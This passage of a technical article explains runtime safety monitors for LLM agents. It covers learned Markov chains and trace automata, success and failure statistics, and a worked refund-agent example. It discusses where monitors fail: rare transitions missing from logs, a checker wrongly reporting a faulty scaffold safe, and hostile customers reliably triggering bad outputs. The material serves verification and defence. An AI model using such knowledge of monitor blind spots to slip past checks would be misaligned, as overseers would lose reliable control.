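where n(s, s′) counts the steps from s to s′, n(s) counts all steps out of s, and k is the number of next states that make sense. While the agent runs, a monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, the latest version of the paper reports:

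| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at 0.9 removes nearly all unsafe runs mainly by removing nearly all runs. The warning looks like the better bargain.

Wang and colleagues also tried the monitor on a driving simulator, whose software isn't a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a violation, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

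Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculated that the household tasks need 530 to 100,000 runs to estimate the probability within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. That margin may be enough for a monitor that acts at 0.5, but it is too wide to support a claim such as "less than 1%". The 95% guarantee also assumes that the next step depends only on the predicates, which they name as a primary threat to the validity of their results.

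*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines from logs without handwritten predicates. It turns each message into a symbol, usually the name of the tool, and uses the last symbol as the state, so the machine has one state per symbol plus a starting state. The machine is built from both successful and failed runs. Including failed runs matters because, on one set of coding runs, a machine built from successes alone had 9 states, while one built from failures had 25. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states and could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in runs not used to build them.

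These machines predict failure fairly well. On five datasets, a classifier that uses statistics gathered at each state ranked a failing run above a successful one 70% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cho and colleagues' version of ProbGuard, which lacked the handwritten predicates ProbGuard normally uses, scored 53% to 72%.

Such a machine would keep too little history to model the refund agent. With the 12 classes as symbols it has 13 states, and its state is the same after one malformed output as after two in a row, so it can't express the rule about three. Cho and colleagues measured how much earlier steps help predict the next one in the coding runs. Uncertainty about the next step was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 given the last step, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. In those runs, the second-last step still adds information, but the third-last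 adds hardly any.

Their procedure also deletes any transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only transition out of its state. This simplifies a model used for prediction, but it is wrong for a safety check, which must catch even a single $900 refund after a $150 approval.

### What the numbers depend on

A proof under arbitrary choice still holds when the model or prompt changes, but a measured probability may not. In the experiments on "The player won because", replacing "player" with "athlete" or "contestant" noticeably changed the probability of male wording. For the manufacturing model, the share of parts with a guaranteed correct plan dropped sharply when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, rose from 1.0 to 1.3.

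Cho and colleagues found that one machine, built from the runs of four language models on customer-service tasks, could replay the runs of each. The possible steps seem to depend mostly on the scaffold and the tasks. The frequencies of those steps transfer less well between models. Failure predictors trained on one model's runs ranked runs correctly 88% of the time on that model, but 79% of the time on another.

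The measured probabilities also depend on the customers. If 2% of outputs were unusable last month, that rate describes last month's customers. A customer who has found a wording that produces unusable outputs can use it every time, so for that customer the probability of an unusable output may be close to 1.

Measured probabilities are also unreliable for rare classes. The faulty scaffold lets a $900 refund through once a human has approved $150, but this happens only if the language model changes the amount after an approval. Suppose only 20 of the 500 logged calls came after an approval, and none changed the amount. A Markov chain built from raw counts gives this change probability zero, so the checker reports that the faulty scaffold is safe. Yet the data are compatible with a rate of up to 14%, at which 20 calls would contain no change about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). ProbGuard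 adds one to each count, so with 12 classes, any class missing from those 20 calls gets a probability of 1/(20 + 12) ≈ 3%. That keeps the violation in the model, but the 3% comes from the formula and not from the agent's behavior. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 calls after an approval with no change of amount.

A log can also miss whole transitions. Cho and colleagues give a bound for independent runs: if each of r transitions occurs in at least a share p of runs, then ln(r/δ)/p runs contain them all with probability at least 1 − δ. The refund agent's full model has 841 transitions. If the rarest occurred in one run in a thousand, the bound gives about 9,700 runs to see them all with 95% confidence. The transitions that matter for safety are probably rarer.

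### Choosing and combining the two

Most agents need both kinds of analysis, for different claims.

| Question about the refund agent | Treatment of the model's output |
|---|---|
| Can a refund above $100 go out without approval? | Arbitrary |
| What can a hostile customer make the agent do? | Arbitrary |
| How many runs end after three unusable outputs in a row? | Measured rate of unusable outputs, arbitrary choice among the rest |
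| How many refunds will staff have to review each day? | Measured |

Arbitrary choice suits claims that the scaffold can enforce by itself, and cases where a single violation does serious harm. The checker has proved the approval rule for every possible output, so measuring how often the model's outputs trigger it would add nothing to the proof. Probabilities suit claims that no scaffold can guarantee, such as how often customers get a final answer. They also suit estimates of cost and workload, where an error of a few percent does little harm.

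For mixed questions, the Markov decision process lets the developer decide whether to leave each choice arbitrary or measure its probability. A sensible default is to leave arbitrary anything a customer can influence, and to measure only things like network failures or empty replies. Customers can also provoke refusals, but doing so mostly harms their own chat, so measuring refusals is defensible here. It wouldn't be if a refusal triggered a payment.

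The two analyses can share one finite model. The developer first runs the search with arbitrary choice and fixes whatever breaks a safety rule, however unlikely it looks. The measured probabilities can then rank the counterexamples that no change to the scaffold can remove, such as the run of refusals. Spieker and colleagues find the most probable violation by giving each transition the length −log p and searching for the shortest path to a bad state. The shortest path is the most probable because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The same search works on the refund agent's 92 states and finds the most probable way for a customer to go unanswered.

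The high end of the interval is the safer figure to check against the limit, and any reported probability should come with the model version, the prompt and the dates of the log. The developer should keep counting unusable outputs after release. If their true rate is still 2%, the next 500 calls will contain 19 or more of them less than 1% of the time. If the count is that high after the provider updates its model, the developer should discard the old estimate and collect a new log. The approval proof still holds unless the update also changed the list of stop reasons or the format that the parser reads.
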